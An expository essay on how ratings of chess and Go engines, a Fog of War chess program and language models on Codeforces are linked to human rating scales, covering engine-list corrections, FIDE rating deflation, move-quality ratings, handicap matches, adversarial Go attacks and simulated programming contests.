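Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, gave a geometric version of the argument. Engines of the time had similar strengths (short-range tactics, stored openings and endgames) and a similar weakness (strategy), so they differed mainly along one dimension, while people differ along many. Two steps of improvement along one dimension put a player two units ahead. If each step can go in either of two independent directions, the average distance by his count is 1.80 units, and with three directions it is 1.71. This analogy does not establish the size of the effect, but it suggests why the same amount of improvement could produce larger gaps among engines than among people.

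Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has helped to develop several engines, says that weaker human players lose less often than the ratings predict because they often choose openings that tend to lead to draws. Games for engine lists start from randomised openings.

All of these explanations imply that the engine scale has the wrong unit as well as the wrong level. Subtracting 100 points from every engine's rating cannot fix the unit. Tomic thought that the Swedish list rated the top engines too high and the bottom ones too low, in which case the correction made in 2000 left the bottom ratings even less accurate. He proposed replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with something between 200 and 300 for games between computers, which would shrink every rating gap by a quarter to a half.

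### Sonas's forecast

In November 2003, Jeff Sonas, a statistician who studies chess ratings, used games between engines and people to argue that engines would not soon become much stronger than grandmasters. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's results would be exactly as expected. Engines' performance rating against people rose from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, but by only another 62 points in 2001–2003. By his analysis, even that last rise came from beating weaker players more heavily, while people rated 2550 or more were doing as well against engines as they had five years earlier. More than 80% of the players in the games behind the 2000 correction were rated below 2550, so he saw no reason to trust the list's ratings of over 2800 as predictions of how engines would do against elite grandmasters.

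The forecast proved wrong in less than two years. In June 2005, Hydra, an engine running on special-purpose hardware, beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, with five wins and a draw. In late 2006, Deep Fritz, a program sold to the public, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, with two wins and four draws.

The second result alone is only weak evidence that Deep Fritz was stronger, because four points out of six correspond to a gap of 120 points with a standard error of about 75. Sonas could also have been right that the list exaggerated engines' progress but wrong that people would keep up. Suppose that engines and the best people were level in 2003, and that engines then gained 35 points a year against people, half of their gain on the list. By 2006 engines would have been 105 points ahead and could have expected 65% of the points, close to the 67% that Deep Fritz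 scored.

### What today's lists rest on

After these matches, top players had little reason to play engines on equal terms, and the games that linked engine ratings to human ratings largely stopped. The wiki's table of SSDF corrections has no entry after 2000, although the page follows the list to 2017. The lists people usually quote now, such as those of the volunteer group CCRL, also come from games between engines, so anyone who wants a human equivalent has to use a rule of thumb.

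Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, proposes

human rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840

where the human rating is that of FIDE, the international chess federation. The two scales agree at 2800, and every gap on the engine list shrinks by 30%. An engine at 3652, the figure given for Stockfish earlier, would come out at 3396 on the human scale. Its lead over Magnus Carlsen would fall from 848 points to 592, and Carlsen's expected share of the points would rise from 0.8% to 3.2%.

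Kaufman replied to Laskos that he had advocated a factor of 75% a quarter of a century earlier. He cited his experience running matches against grandmasters. The engine Komodo was about 300 points ahead of older versions of the engine Rybka on engine lists, but only about 200 points ahead in results against people. These are round numbers from various kinds of handicap matches.

Another participant, using the name nimh, built conversion tables by comparing the quality of human and engine play. The table below shows two of them alongside Laskos's rule.

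| CCRL rating | Laskos's rule | One nimh table | Another nimh table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1890 | 2080 | 624 |
| 2000 | 2240 | 2690 | 2318 |
| 2800 | 2800 | 2870 | 2963 |
| 3200 | 3080 | 2910 | 3069 |

At 1500 the estimates differ by more than 1,400 points. They are much closer at 3200, though nobody had data there. nimh had too few games between equal players below 1700 or above 2800 on the human scale, and extrapolated beyond both ends. Laskos objected that the curves overfitted a few points.

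The few direct observations are no more precise. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster then rated near 2600, once played eight games against Rybka at tournament pace. He had White in every game, drew two and lost six. From this result, Kaufman estimated Rybka's human rating at nearly 3000, after allowing for White's advantage. The standard error from eight such games is about 120 points. The result also depended on Kaufman's opening book, which he had designed to avoid easy draws. He thought that Carlsen, playing White, could draw some games against a top engine with a standard book, but would rarely draw against one with a book like this. An engine's human rating may therefore depend on its opening book.

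A programmer in the same discussion had played many games against his own engine, which CCRL rated at 1441, and scored 28%. His last official rating was 1456. If he was still playing at that level, which he doubted, the engine's rating would be about 1620. This evidence comes from one person playing an engine he knew well, but it fits Tomic's view that the lists rate weak engines too low.

These chains now include language models. The hobby list *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates them from games against engines with assumed ratings on Lichess, an online chess site, and then converts the result to an estimated FIDE rating. A November 2026 version of Google's Gemini 4 has a Lichess rating of 2243 after 13 games, with a 95% interval from 2038 to 2449, and an estimated FIDE rating of about 2132. The interval applies only to the Lichess rating, and the conversion to FIDE introduces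 further error.

### Drift in human ratings

The human scale has moved as well. Under FIDE's tables, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report for FIDE, Sonas (2024) found that such favourites scored only 68% over five years of rated games, which corresponds to a true gap of about 130 points.

The ratings were even more stretched lower down the list. Sonas compared the results of players rated near 1000 and players rated near 2000 against opponents rated near 1400. The first group performed at 1144 and the second at 1731, so a rating gap of about 1,000 points reflected a difference in strength of just under 600.

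Age could explain some of this, since juniors improve faster than their ratings and older players decline. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, an earlier supplement to the proposal, Sonas (2023) therefore identified an age range, 20 to 38, in which players on average scored exactly as their ratings predicted. He maintained that ratings were too spread out for everyone, including this group.

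FIDE calculated a newcomer's first rating from a handful of games, so a few bad results could make it much too low. Suppose a player of true strength 1500 enters the list at 1100 and meets an established player who is correctly rated at 1500. The established player's expected score in the rating tables is 92%, but they score 50% on average. Ratings for such players usually change by 20 points times the difference between actual and expected score, so the established player loses about 8 points per game. They are now slightly underrated themselves, and take points from their next opponents.

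Between 2010 and 2013, newcomers whose first ratings were too low did little damage to the rating pool, because others started too high and gave points back. This balance disappeared after FIDE lowered its minimum rating to 1000. The most common first ratings were then between 1000 and 1199, and the players who received them gained the most points in their next games. Sonas found that the loss of points spread upwards through the pool and reached elite players last, since they mostly play each other. He estimated that about 110 million rating points were missing in total.

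In March 2024, FIDE made a one-off correction on Sonas's advice. Every player rated below 2000 gained 40% of the difference between their rating and 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1900 became 1940. The minimum rating rose to 1400. FIDE also now calculates a player's first rating as if they had drawn two extra games against opponents rated 1800, which pulls extreme results towards the middle. The correction restored about 70 million points, and Sonas's simulations suggested that it would remove roughly two-thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores. It did not change ratings above 2000, though he thought these were too spread out as well.

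Deflation may have continued since the correction. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* reports that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, while some 3,500 new players joined each month. This is weak evidence by itself, because if most newcomers are below average, the average falls even when every rating is correct. The same applies to the falling percentiles in the article. A better test would repeat Sonas's comparison of actual and expected scores on games played since the correction. The article also compares FIDE ratings with those of an alternative system and finds that players with the same FIDE rating differ systematically in strength between countries, because players from different countries play each other too rarely. This is a more serious problem for treating the human list as one scale.

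FIDE also keeps changing how it calculates top players' ratings. Its rules treated any difference above 400 points as 400, so a top grandmaster gained 0.8 points for beating even a very weak player. In September 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), FIDE abolished the rule for players above 2650 from October. Nine points is tiny compared with the uncertainty in linking human ratings to engine ratings. But if deflation lowered every elite player's rating by 50 points, the nominal gap between Stockfish and Carlsen would grow by 50 even if neither played any differently.

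### Rating the moves instead of the results

Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth avoid the problem of separate pools by ignoring game results. An engine evaluates the moves available in each position, and a statistical model estimates a player's skill from the moves they chose. Players who never met, or who lived a century apart, can then be compared through the same engine, which serves as an anchor in the way a shared question does between two tests.

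Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the engine Rybka 3 with a fixed search depth. Let p_0 be the probability that a player chooses the move with the best evaluation, and p_i the probability of another move whose evaluation is worse by δ_i, in pawns. The model says

p_i = p_0^(exp((δ_i / s)^c))

with all the probabilities adding up to 1. A smaller s means that the player notices smaller differences between moves, and a larger c means that they avoid bad moves more reliably. The model also scales δ_i down when one side is well ahead or behind, because people's average errors grow with the size of the advantage.

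In a level position with only two moves, one of them a pawn worse than the other, the model gives the worse move a probability of 10% for players rated 2700 and 21% for players rated 1600. The fitted values are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for the 2700 players, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for the 1600 players.

Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games between players who both had ratings close to the same round number, such as 2400 or 2500, in three periods. Skill at a given rating hardly changed. For players rated 2400, s was 0.103 in both 1976–1979 and 1991–1994, and 0.100 in 2006–2009. The moves show little or no sign of the rating inflation that many chess players believe in, which would make a 2600 player today weaker than one in the 1970s. If anything, they suggest slight deflation. If a 2400 player in 2008 chose moves about as well as one in 1992, general improvement at a given rating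 can't explain much of the Swedish list's 100-point error, although Sonas had suggested that people became objectively stronger after 1991. Learning to play against computers in particular could still explain it.

Sonas's finding of severe distortion seems to contradict this mostly because the two studies looked at different things. Regan and Haworth's data ended in 2009 and went no lower than 1600, while the worst stretching came later and at lower ratings. They also used only games between equals, which cannot show whether a 200-point favourite scores the expected 76%.

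In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, Regan (2023) extended the analysis to recent games by players rated as low as 1000. The relationship between rating and move quality was no longer a straight line but bent at about 2000, as Sonas's results implied. Straightening it would mean raising ratings of 1000 by 335 to 400 points, close to the 400 that Sonas had reached from game results alone. This agreement is strong support because the two methods share almost no assumptions. Regan still considered any correction from 200 to 400 points defensible.

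Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, fitted a standard population-growth curve to the number of master-level players, those rated above about 2200, and predicted that it would level off near 22,250. It did level off, staying between 20,000 and 21,000 for over a decade. Sonas, however, reads the plateau as a sign of deflation, because very many young players had joined the list and some of them should have become masters. The curve fits the count well but does not explain why the number of masters should stop growing while the pool below them was growing so fast.

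Intrinsic ratings look like a way to put Stockfish and Carlsen on one scale, but they work poorly for players near or above the strength of the judging engine. Rybka 3, at the depth used in the 2011 study, itself played at only about 2650 to 2700. If a player finds a move that is better than the engine's choice and the engine fails to see why, the model counts it as an error. Regan and colleagues convert the expected error per move to a rating with

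rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error

so a player who agreed with Rybka's evaluation on every move would get 3571, and nobody could get more. They consider this a reasonable figure for perfect play. If a 2800 player can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, the Elo formula puts that opponent at about 3600. But the ceiling moves with the measure. Using a newer engine, Regan extended a straight line through the human data and found that a player who always chose the engine's first move would be at about 5400. For one who always chose one of its top three moves, it would be about 4000. Even the best engines agree with each other on only 75–80% of moves at his settings.

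With a stronger judge, the method would work up to a higher level of play, but it would still assume that an engine and a person who lose the same amount per move are equally hard to beat. Regan and colleagues estimated the conversion entirely from human games, and they note that the model measures how players handle the problems they face, not how many they create for their opponents.

### Handicap games

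People still play top engines in games where the engine starts without one of its pieces. The handicap brings the score closer to even, which makes each game more informative. Most of these games involve Leela Chess Zero, a free engine based on a neural network. Its developers have made special versions for handicap play, and these had played over a million games on Lichess by December 2025.

The table's results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (both 2025), and from Kaufman's posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (a discussion with Blass, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Most blitz games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds per move. In the classical games, people had at least an hour, while Leela still moved within seconds.

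| Missing piece and pace | Opponent | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, fast games, March 2024 | David Navara | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Knight, fast games, December 2024 | Awonder Liang | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Knight, classical, January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Knight, blitz, January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Rook, blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
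| Rook, blitz, from February 2025 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook, classical, November 2025 | Club players to international masters | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

These games set a lower limit on the engine's strength, because Leela with all its pieces is surely at least as strong as Leela without a rook. Leela had a performance rating of 2909, with a standard error of about 45, against top-50 grandmasters whose average rating was 2714. A full-strength engine is therefore far stronger at blitz than the average elite grandmaster. Caruana was second in the world when he scored half a point in nine games with an extra knight. These results show that engines are better at blitz than the best people, even without a common rating scale.

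Classical games give a much lower minimum for the engine's rating. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a classical match would be fair against an opponent rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight. The handicap games alone therefore show only that the engine with all its pieces is above 2600 at this pace, and the best humans are rated higher than 2600.

Converting an engine's rating when it plays without a knight into a rating for the complete engine requires knowing how many Elo points a knight is worth, but no single number exists because the value depends on the players. An extra knight often makes little difference between two beginners but nearly always decides a game between two top engines. An analyst could measure the knight's value by having engines play each other with and without it, but this would give its value among engines, and rating gaps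 among engines may not carry over to people.

The engine in these games is also not quite the same as the one on the lists. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Between their matches, Leela's developers replaced an ordinary network with one specialised for handicap play, and Leela's score rose from 30% to 68%, equivalent to about 275 Elo points. Two short matches give only a very rough measure, but the developers also credit the new network with a tremendous improvement. Training an engine to keep lost positions complicated can clearly raise its handicap rating without raising its rating in normal games.

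Even for one version at one handicap, the human rating depends on the playing conditions and the rating scale. Without a rook, Leela performed about 600 points lower in classical games than in blitz. In the classical event, it performed at 2321 overall but at 2417 against titled players, because it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker opponents accept and stronger ones decline. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a version that gave up its queen in return for a knight and played over 400 blitz games against masters and grandmasters. Its results correspond to ratings of 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com.

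Measuring the gap directly would require games from the normal starting position in which people get at least a few draws. If Stockfish leads Carlsen by 848 points, he should get one or two draws in a hundred games. If Laskos's rule is right and the lead is 592, he should get about six. A match of two or three hundred classical games would probably be enough to distinguish between the two figures, provided that both sides agreed beforehand on the engine's opening book, but no top player has an obvious reason to play one.

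## Ratings that change with the opponents

Engine lists lost their link to human ratings when engines and people stopped playing each other on equal terms. Some programs still play both, but their ratings can depend heavily on which they play. Google DeepMind rated one chess program twice on Lichess. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people alone, and 2299 when nearly all its opponents were other programs (bots).

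### One program with two ratings

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) studied how well a neural network could play chess without searching ahead. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict how Stockfish would evaluate each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The largest version has 270 million parameters and plays the move with the highest predicted value.

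The program played 174 games for the higher rating and 228 for the lower one. If its scores were fairly even, the link-error formula gives standard errors of about 26 and 23 points for the ratings, and 35 for their difference. That difference is 596 points, or 17 standard errors. Even if the program scored 90% against both kinds of opponent, the difference would still be ten standard errors. These figures are rough because Lichess uses a more elaborate formula than Elo's, but chance can't explain the gap.

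The lower rating also agrees with the results of a private tournament of 22,000 games that Ruoss and colleagues ran among their own networks and several engines. A version of Stockfish finished 412 points ahead of the 270-million-parameter network in that tournament and was 414 points ahead on Lichess, where both played mostly bots. The gaps matched less closely for some other programs, but the largest discrepancy was 238 points, far below 596.

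Anyone who ignored the opponents would wrongly rank the network above that version of Stockfish. Stockfish had a Lichess rating of 2713, and the network had 2895 against people, but the tournament ratings imply that Stockfish would score about 91% against the network.

New players on the site start at 1500, according to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, and the same formula then applies to people and bots, so all blitz players are nominally in one pool. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people and bots effectively form two separate pools. Most people on the site rarely play bots, and less than 4.5% of the games behind the bot ratings were against people. With so few games between the two groups, their ratings may have settled at different levels.

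They also give two explanations that concern the program itself. It is bad at finishing won games because it rates many winning moves as equally good and may switch between plans. People often resign in such positions, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. The program also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

If the pools have different rating levels, any bot would gain about 600 points by playing only people. If the program's own habits are responsible, it is stronger relative to people than relative to bots, and another bot might gain much less. To find out, one could take an unrelated bot that is rated about 2300 and finishes its won games properly, and have it play only people. Ruoss and colleagues tested only their largest network this way because the games take so long.

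They claim that the network plays at grandmaster level only in games against people. This claim needs no link between separate rating pools, because the network earned its 2895 rating against people in a pool where grandmasters also play. But it applies only to online blitz, and they note that opponents who played the network repeatedly might find weaknesses in its largely predictable play.

A program's rating can vary with the pace of the games even if the program gains nothing from extra time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put Leela Chess Zero's network on Lichess without its usual search. Its rating was 2306 at bullet, the fastest pace, 2099 at blitz and 2237 at rapid, the slowest of the three. The network chose its moves in the same way each time, so the differences must come from its opponents, the level of each rating pool or chance.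 People playing better with more time cannot be the only cause, because the rapid rating would then be the lowest.

### Programs that beat each other in a circle

If two rating pools differ only in level, an analyst can correct for the difference with a single constant. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a technical report on a chess network that follows written instructions about style, shows a problem that no constant can fix. Badanin first rated programs by having each play about 1,000 games against Stockfish, weakened to a nominal rating of 2000. He then had his own networks play the other programs directly, mostly in matches of 1,000 games.

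Two of his networks, the general Player-Base and a version of it trained further on Magnus Carlsen's games, had ratings of 1890 and 1903 against Stockfish. Otter, a network designed to play like people, was rated 2021, and ChessLFM, a small language model retrained for chess and helped by a shallow search, was rated 2001. Both lower-rated networks beat both higher-rated programs.

| Match | Rating difference | Expected score | Actual score |
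|---|---|---|---|
| Player-Base against Otter | −131 | 32% | 56.1% |
| Player-Base against ChessLFM | −111 | 35% | 57.5% |
| Carlsen version against Otter | −118 | 34% | 61.1% |
| Carlsen version against ChessLFM | −98 | 36% | 59.7% |

The standard error of a score over 1,000 games is at most 1.6 percentage points, so these are not lucky results.

The results among three of the players are intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Stockfish scored about 65% against Player-Base, Player-Base scored 56% against Otter, and Otter scored about 53% against Stockfish. A single rating per player cannot represent these results, because Stockfish would need a higher rating than Player-Base, Player-Base a higher rating than Otter, and Otter a higher rating than Stockfish.

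The loop check for linked tests also measures the size of this problem. Its three scores correspond to leads of 110, 43 and 21 Elo points, which should sum to about zero but sum to 174, with a standard error of about 18.

A model can allow for circles by giving each player i two further numbers, u_i and v_i, which describe its style:

lead of i over j = r_i − r_j + (u_i v_j − u_j v_i)

The ratings r still cancel around any loop, but the terms in brackets need not cancel. One way to fit the three results above is to attribute 58 points of each lead to style, which would put Stockfish's rating 37 points above Otter's and 52 above Player-Base's. But a new opponent has its own u and v, so its rating alone is not enough to predict its results. If all the data come from games between programs, they do not show where people would fit.

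Badanin also fitted the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to all 64,746 games, keeping Stockfish at 2000. Player-Base rose to 2006 and Otter fell to 1972, which agrees with the result of the match between them. But these ratings imply that Player-Base should score about 51% against Stockfish, and it actually scored 35%. The method makes each player's total expected score equal its total actual score, but its predictions for individual pairings can be far off. A player's rating therefore depends on whom it played and how often. Badanin acknowledges that the remaining intransitivity makes the model's error margins, about 10 points for Player-Base, too narrow.

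The choice of a single reference opponent can matter even more. Against a weakened Stockfish, the network Maia-2 was rated 1657 and ChessLFM without its search 1687, so they looked about equal. But Badanin's basic network scored 65% against Maia-2 and 91.5% against ChessLFM, which would put Maia-2 about 300 points ahead. He points out that the weakened Stockfish mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes. Some programs may handle that mixture much better than others.

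DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network, also in these tests, was rated 2505 against Stockfish and 2418 in the combined fit, on a scale not tied to Lichess or human ratings. Against Stockfish it was rated below the 136-million-parameter version, although it had finished above that version in DeepMind's own tournament.

### How ten games tied AlphaGo to people

In 2016, DeepMind published Elo ratings for several versions of AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, based on a tournament with other Go programs. To relate these to human ratings, DeepMind used AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion, and fixed the scale by giving him his existing human rating of 2908. The version of AlphaGo that played him, which ran on many computers at once, was rated 3140.

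AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0 and three of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind used all ten results to rate Fan Hui on the same scale as the programs. A score of 8–2 corresponds to a lead of 241 points, close to the published difference of 232. The standard error is about 137 points, and an exact 95% interval runs from 39 points behind to 635 ahead. The formal games alone give a lead of at least 34 points, with no upper limit.

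This link error affects every program on the list equally. If the true difference between AlphaGo and Fan Hui was 100 points rather than 232, all the programs' ratings were about 130 points too high on the human scale. Fan Hui also had an hour plus some extra time in the formal games, while the programs had about five seconds per move in their tournament. DeepMind ignored this difference in time limits when it combined the results.

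It is also unclear whether a point meant the same among programs as among people. DeepMind equated 230 points with roughly one amateur rank on KGS, an online Go server. Two of the other programs, Crazy Stone and Pachi, had reached ranks four steps apart there, which would be 920 points, but they were 631 points apart in the tournament. This is only a rough check because the versions on KGS may have been different, but the gap was smaller among programs than among people, the reverse of what critics of the chess lists suspected.

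When DeepMind rated later versions in 2017, it included AlphaGo's games against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, the second of whom it had beaten 4–1. DeepMind said the ratings would be unrealistically high without human results, because versions of AlphaGo had learned by playing against themselves. By then there was better evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than the best human players. In January 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master beat top players 60–0. If we treat those players as one opponent, the result puts Master at least 516 points ahead of them.

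### Beating a stronger program by playing badly

A program can play far better than professionals in ordinary games and still lose to a player that almost anyone could beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These adversarial policies won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it normally plays above human level. On the Elo scale, that win rate would put them at least 600 points ahead of it.

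Yet the adversaries play Go badly, and human amateurs can beat them. They win by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. In the best-known attack, KataGo's stones form a closed loop around some of the adversary's, and KataGo does not defend the loop until it is too late to save it.

Suppose an analyst wants to compare amateurs with KataGo but has only the games each played against the adversary. The amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, so the Bradley–Terry model rates the amateurs more than 600 points above KataGo. The games connect all the players, but the adversary is a poor basis for comparing them because it is far stronger against KataGo than against people.

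The attack also works against other strong Go programs without further training. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help during the game. KataGo was therefore better than any person playing normal Go, but not better than experts who knew the attack. Its rating would not reflect this if none of its rated opponents used the attack.

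Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the attacks already known, but none stopped new adversaries trained to beat the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the closed loop.

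This resembles what the Swedish association suspected when people learned to beat older chess engines, except that here a computer searched for ways to win. A program's high score against every known opponent is better evidence of how it will do against those opponents than against a future one that has had the chance to study it.

### A match that needs no link

The simplest way to avoid a doubtful link is to have the program play the person. Zhang and Sandholm did this in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026) with Obscuro, their program for Fog of War chess. In this variant, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Obscuro won 16 of 20 games and lost 4 against the player then ranked first on Chess.com's Fog of War blitz list, who was rated 2318.

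If the two were equally strong, the probability of a result at least this one-sided in either direction would be 0.0118. The score corresponds to a lead of 241 points, the same as AlphaGo's 8–2, but with twice as many games the exact 95% interval is narrower, from 44 to 486 points, and no longer includes zero. The result is therefore good evidence that Obscuro was stronger than this player under the conditions of the match. This conclusion does not depend on how the 2318 was calculated, or on whether ratings among programs mean the same as ratings among people.

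The claim that Obscuro is superhuman also covers people who did not play it. Zhang and Sandholm also report 100 completed games against players rated between 1450 and 2006, of which Obscuro won 97. They left out another 17 games for reasons such as lost connections and opponents losing on purpose. Even if all 17 counted as losses, Obscuro would have scored 83%. These results make it unlikely that many ordinary players have a style that troubles the program, but they provide no information about players rated between 2006 and 2318.

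The best human players may also become stronger. The rating list had about 19,000 active players in April 2025, far fewer than play ordinary chess, and someone who devoted years to the variant might become much better than its current leader. Every game between Obscuro and a person allowed each side three minutes plus two seconds per move. This was a fair choice because slow games are rare in Fog of War chess, but people might gain more from extra time than Obscuro does. Obscuro scored only 52.3% with 16 seconds per move against a copy of itself with 8.

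The human player had little opportunity to prepare. The match consisted of ten games on each of two days, which left one night to study the first ten. The attacks on KataGo came from programs trained to find its weaknesses, and people learned them afterwards. The 20 games don't show how a person would do after months of study with that kind of help.

Obscuro's design gives some reason to expect it to hold up better than KataGo. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an exact equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against every opponent, however well prepared or unusual in style, if each side moves first equally often. Obscuro tries to approximate such a strategy and sometimes chooses between moves at random, which makes it harder to exploit. But it examines only a sample of the possible positions and drops parts of the game that may matter, and Zhang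 and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not always sound in theory. Training an adversary solely to beat Obscuro, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, would be a much harder test than another match against a strong human player.

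## Programming contest ratings given to language models

Matches between programs and top players are hard to arrange, so developers of language models often simulate a contest. Google's February 2026 announcement *Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives the model an Elo rating of 3455 on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Google calculated this rating itself, using problems from earlier contests.

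Programming contest ratings avoid the main defect of the chess lists because the model and the human entrants face the same problems. These problems link the two groups as shared questions link two tests. The conditions can still differ, and changing them can shift a rating by hundreds of points.

### From a rank to a rating

Entrants in a Codeforces round solve problems against the clock, and their points determine a ranking. The site's founder, writing as MikeMirzayanov, explained in 2010 that a formula very close to Elo's gives the probability that one entrant finishes above another. Adding up these probabilities gives the place that a newcomer rated R should expect among entrants rated R_1, R_2 and so on:

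expected rank = 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((R − R_i)/400))

Each term is the chance that entrant i finishes above the newcomer. To rate a model, an analyst scores its solutions, finds the rank it would have had, and looks for the R at which the expected rank equals that rank.

Suppose four people rated 2400, 2000, 1800 and 1600 enter a contest, and the model's points would have put it second. If the model's rating were 2100, the four people's chances of finishing above it would be 0.85, 0.36, 0.15 and 0.05, and its expected rank, one plus their sum, would be 2.41. That is worse than second, so its rating must be higher. At 2245 the chances are 0.71, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.02, which sum to 1, so the model's rating is 2245. Third place would have given it 1927. First place would give no rating, because the chances would have to sum to zero, which no finite rating achieves. Real contests have far more entrants,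 so a difference of one place usually changes the rating much less, except near the top, where there are few people.

### Three designs from 2025

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated each model's rating from its ranks in 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024. It chose the rating that made those ranks most probable, and averaged so that contests with more entrants did not count for more. This is sensible, because all the comparisons within one contest depend on the same performance by the model. OpenAI's o3 was rated 2724, above 99.8% of active participants, and the earlier models o1 and GPT-4o were rated 1673 and 808. OpenAI checked the method by applying it to people, and it recovered their known ratings.

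CodeElo, a benchmark from January 2025, also calculates ratings from ranks. It submits the model's programs to Codeforces, which judges them with its official tests. OpenAI instead ran the tests on its own machines and submitted only some solutions to Codeforces to confirm that the verdicts matched.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's rating from which problems it solves and which it fails, without using ranks. After each contest, Codeforces gives every problem a difficulty rating, which is the rating at which an entrant has a 50% chance of solving it. The paper treats each problem as an opponent with that rating. It also uses a prior, which pulls the estimate towards a value chosen in advance. The method does not take speed into account. The best model in the main comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, got 2116 and solved none of the problems rated above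 3000, though later models have done better.

OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini, about 600 points more than Zheng and colleagues did. Zheng and colleagues allowed one attempt per problem and no tools, while OpenAI allowed several attempts and let the model run code. When Zheng and colleagues gave a medium-effort version of o4-mini ten attempts, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They attribute most of the remaining gap to tools, which let a model compile its program and test it on small cases. Their limits are arguably too strict, because the difficulty ratings come from people who could compile their code and try again after a failure.

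### What the number of attempts is worth

OpenAI published o3's results on each of the 102 problems in its 12 contests. The model wrote 1,162 solutions to each problem, and a learned scoring function picked up to ten to submit. From these results one can calculate how o3 would have done under other rules. To convert a number of solved problems into a rating, take the difficulty ratings d_i and find the R that satisfies

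Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((d_i − R)/400)) = number solved

This is LiveCodeBench Pro's method without the prior.

| Submissions per problem | Problems solved | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One, picked at random | 46 | 2110 |
| Ten, picked at random | 62 | 2530 |
| One, picked by the scoring function | 62 | 2530 |
| Ten, picked by the scoring function | 73 | 2830 |

The rating varies by about 720 points even though the model and the problems stay the same. Each figure has a standard error of about 70 points, but the differences between them are more reliable because all the figures come from the same problems. The last figure is about 100 points above OpenAI's 2724, which is based on ranks and also accounts for speed.

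Most of the benefit came from writing many solutions and choosing well among them. On one problem rated 2300, only 6 of the 1,162 solutions were correct, and the scoring function ranked one of those six first. Human contestants can also resubmit after a failure, though they lose points, but nobody can write 1,162 programs during a contest. The published rating can still describe the whole system as OpenAI ran it, but someone who asks the model for one answer will get much weaker performance than the rating suggests.

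*Solvita* (2026) illustrates the same point with newer models. It describes a system in which language models work in a loop of agents, and it calculates ratings using CodeElo's method. Three models rated between 2700 and 2850 on their own all passed 3000 inside the loop.

### Time, choice of contests and leaked problems

Faster solutions earn more points on Codeforces, and a model can work on all the problems at once. OpenAI reduced this advantage by giving o3 the median score of the people who had solved each problem after the same number of failed attempts. The rating would have been higher if it had been based on the model's real thinking time with enough hardware. Zheng and colleagues estimate that assuming unlimited typing speed adds 200 to 300 points to a rating. The model kept one small advantage in OpenAI's simulation because it could keep submitting until a program passed the full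 set of tests, while a person sees only the results of preliminary tests during the contest.

The choice of contests affects a model's rating even when the rating method accounts for difficulty. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high a rating of 2235 on Codeforces' Educational rounds, which favour textbook techniques, and 1840 on rounds open to everyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 1838 and 1580 respectively. OpenAI used no Educational rounds, whereas *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes several in its simulated contests.

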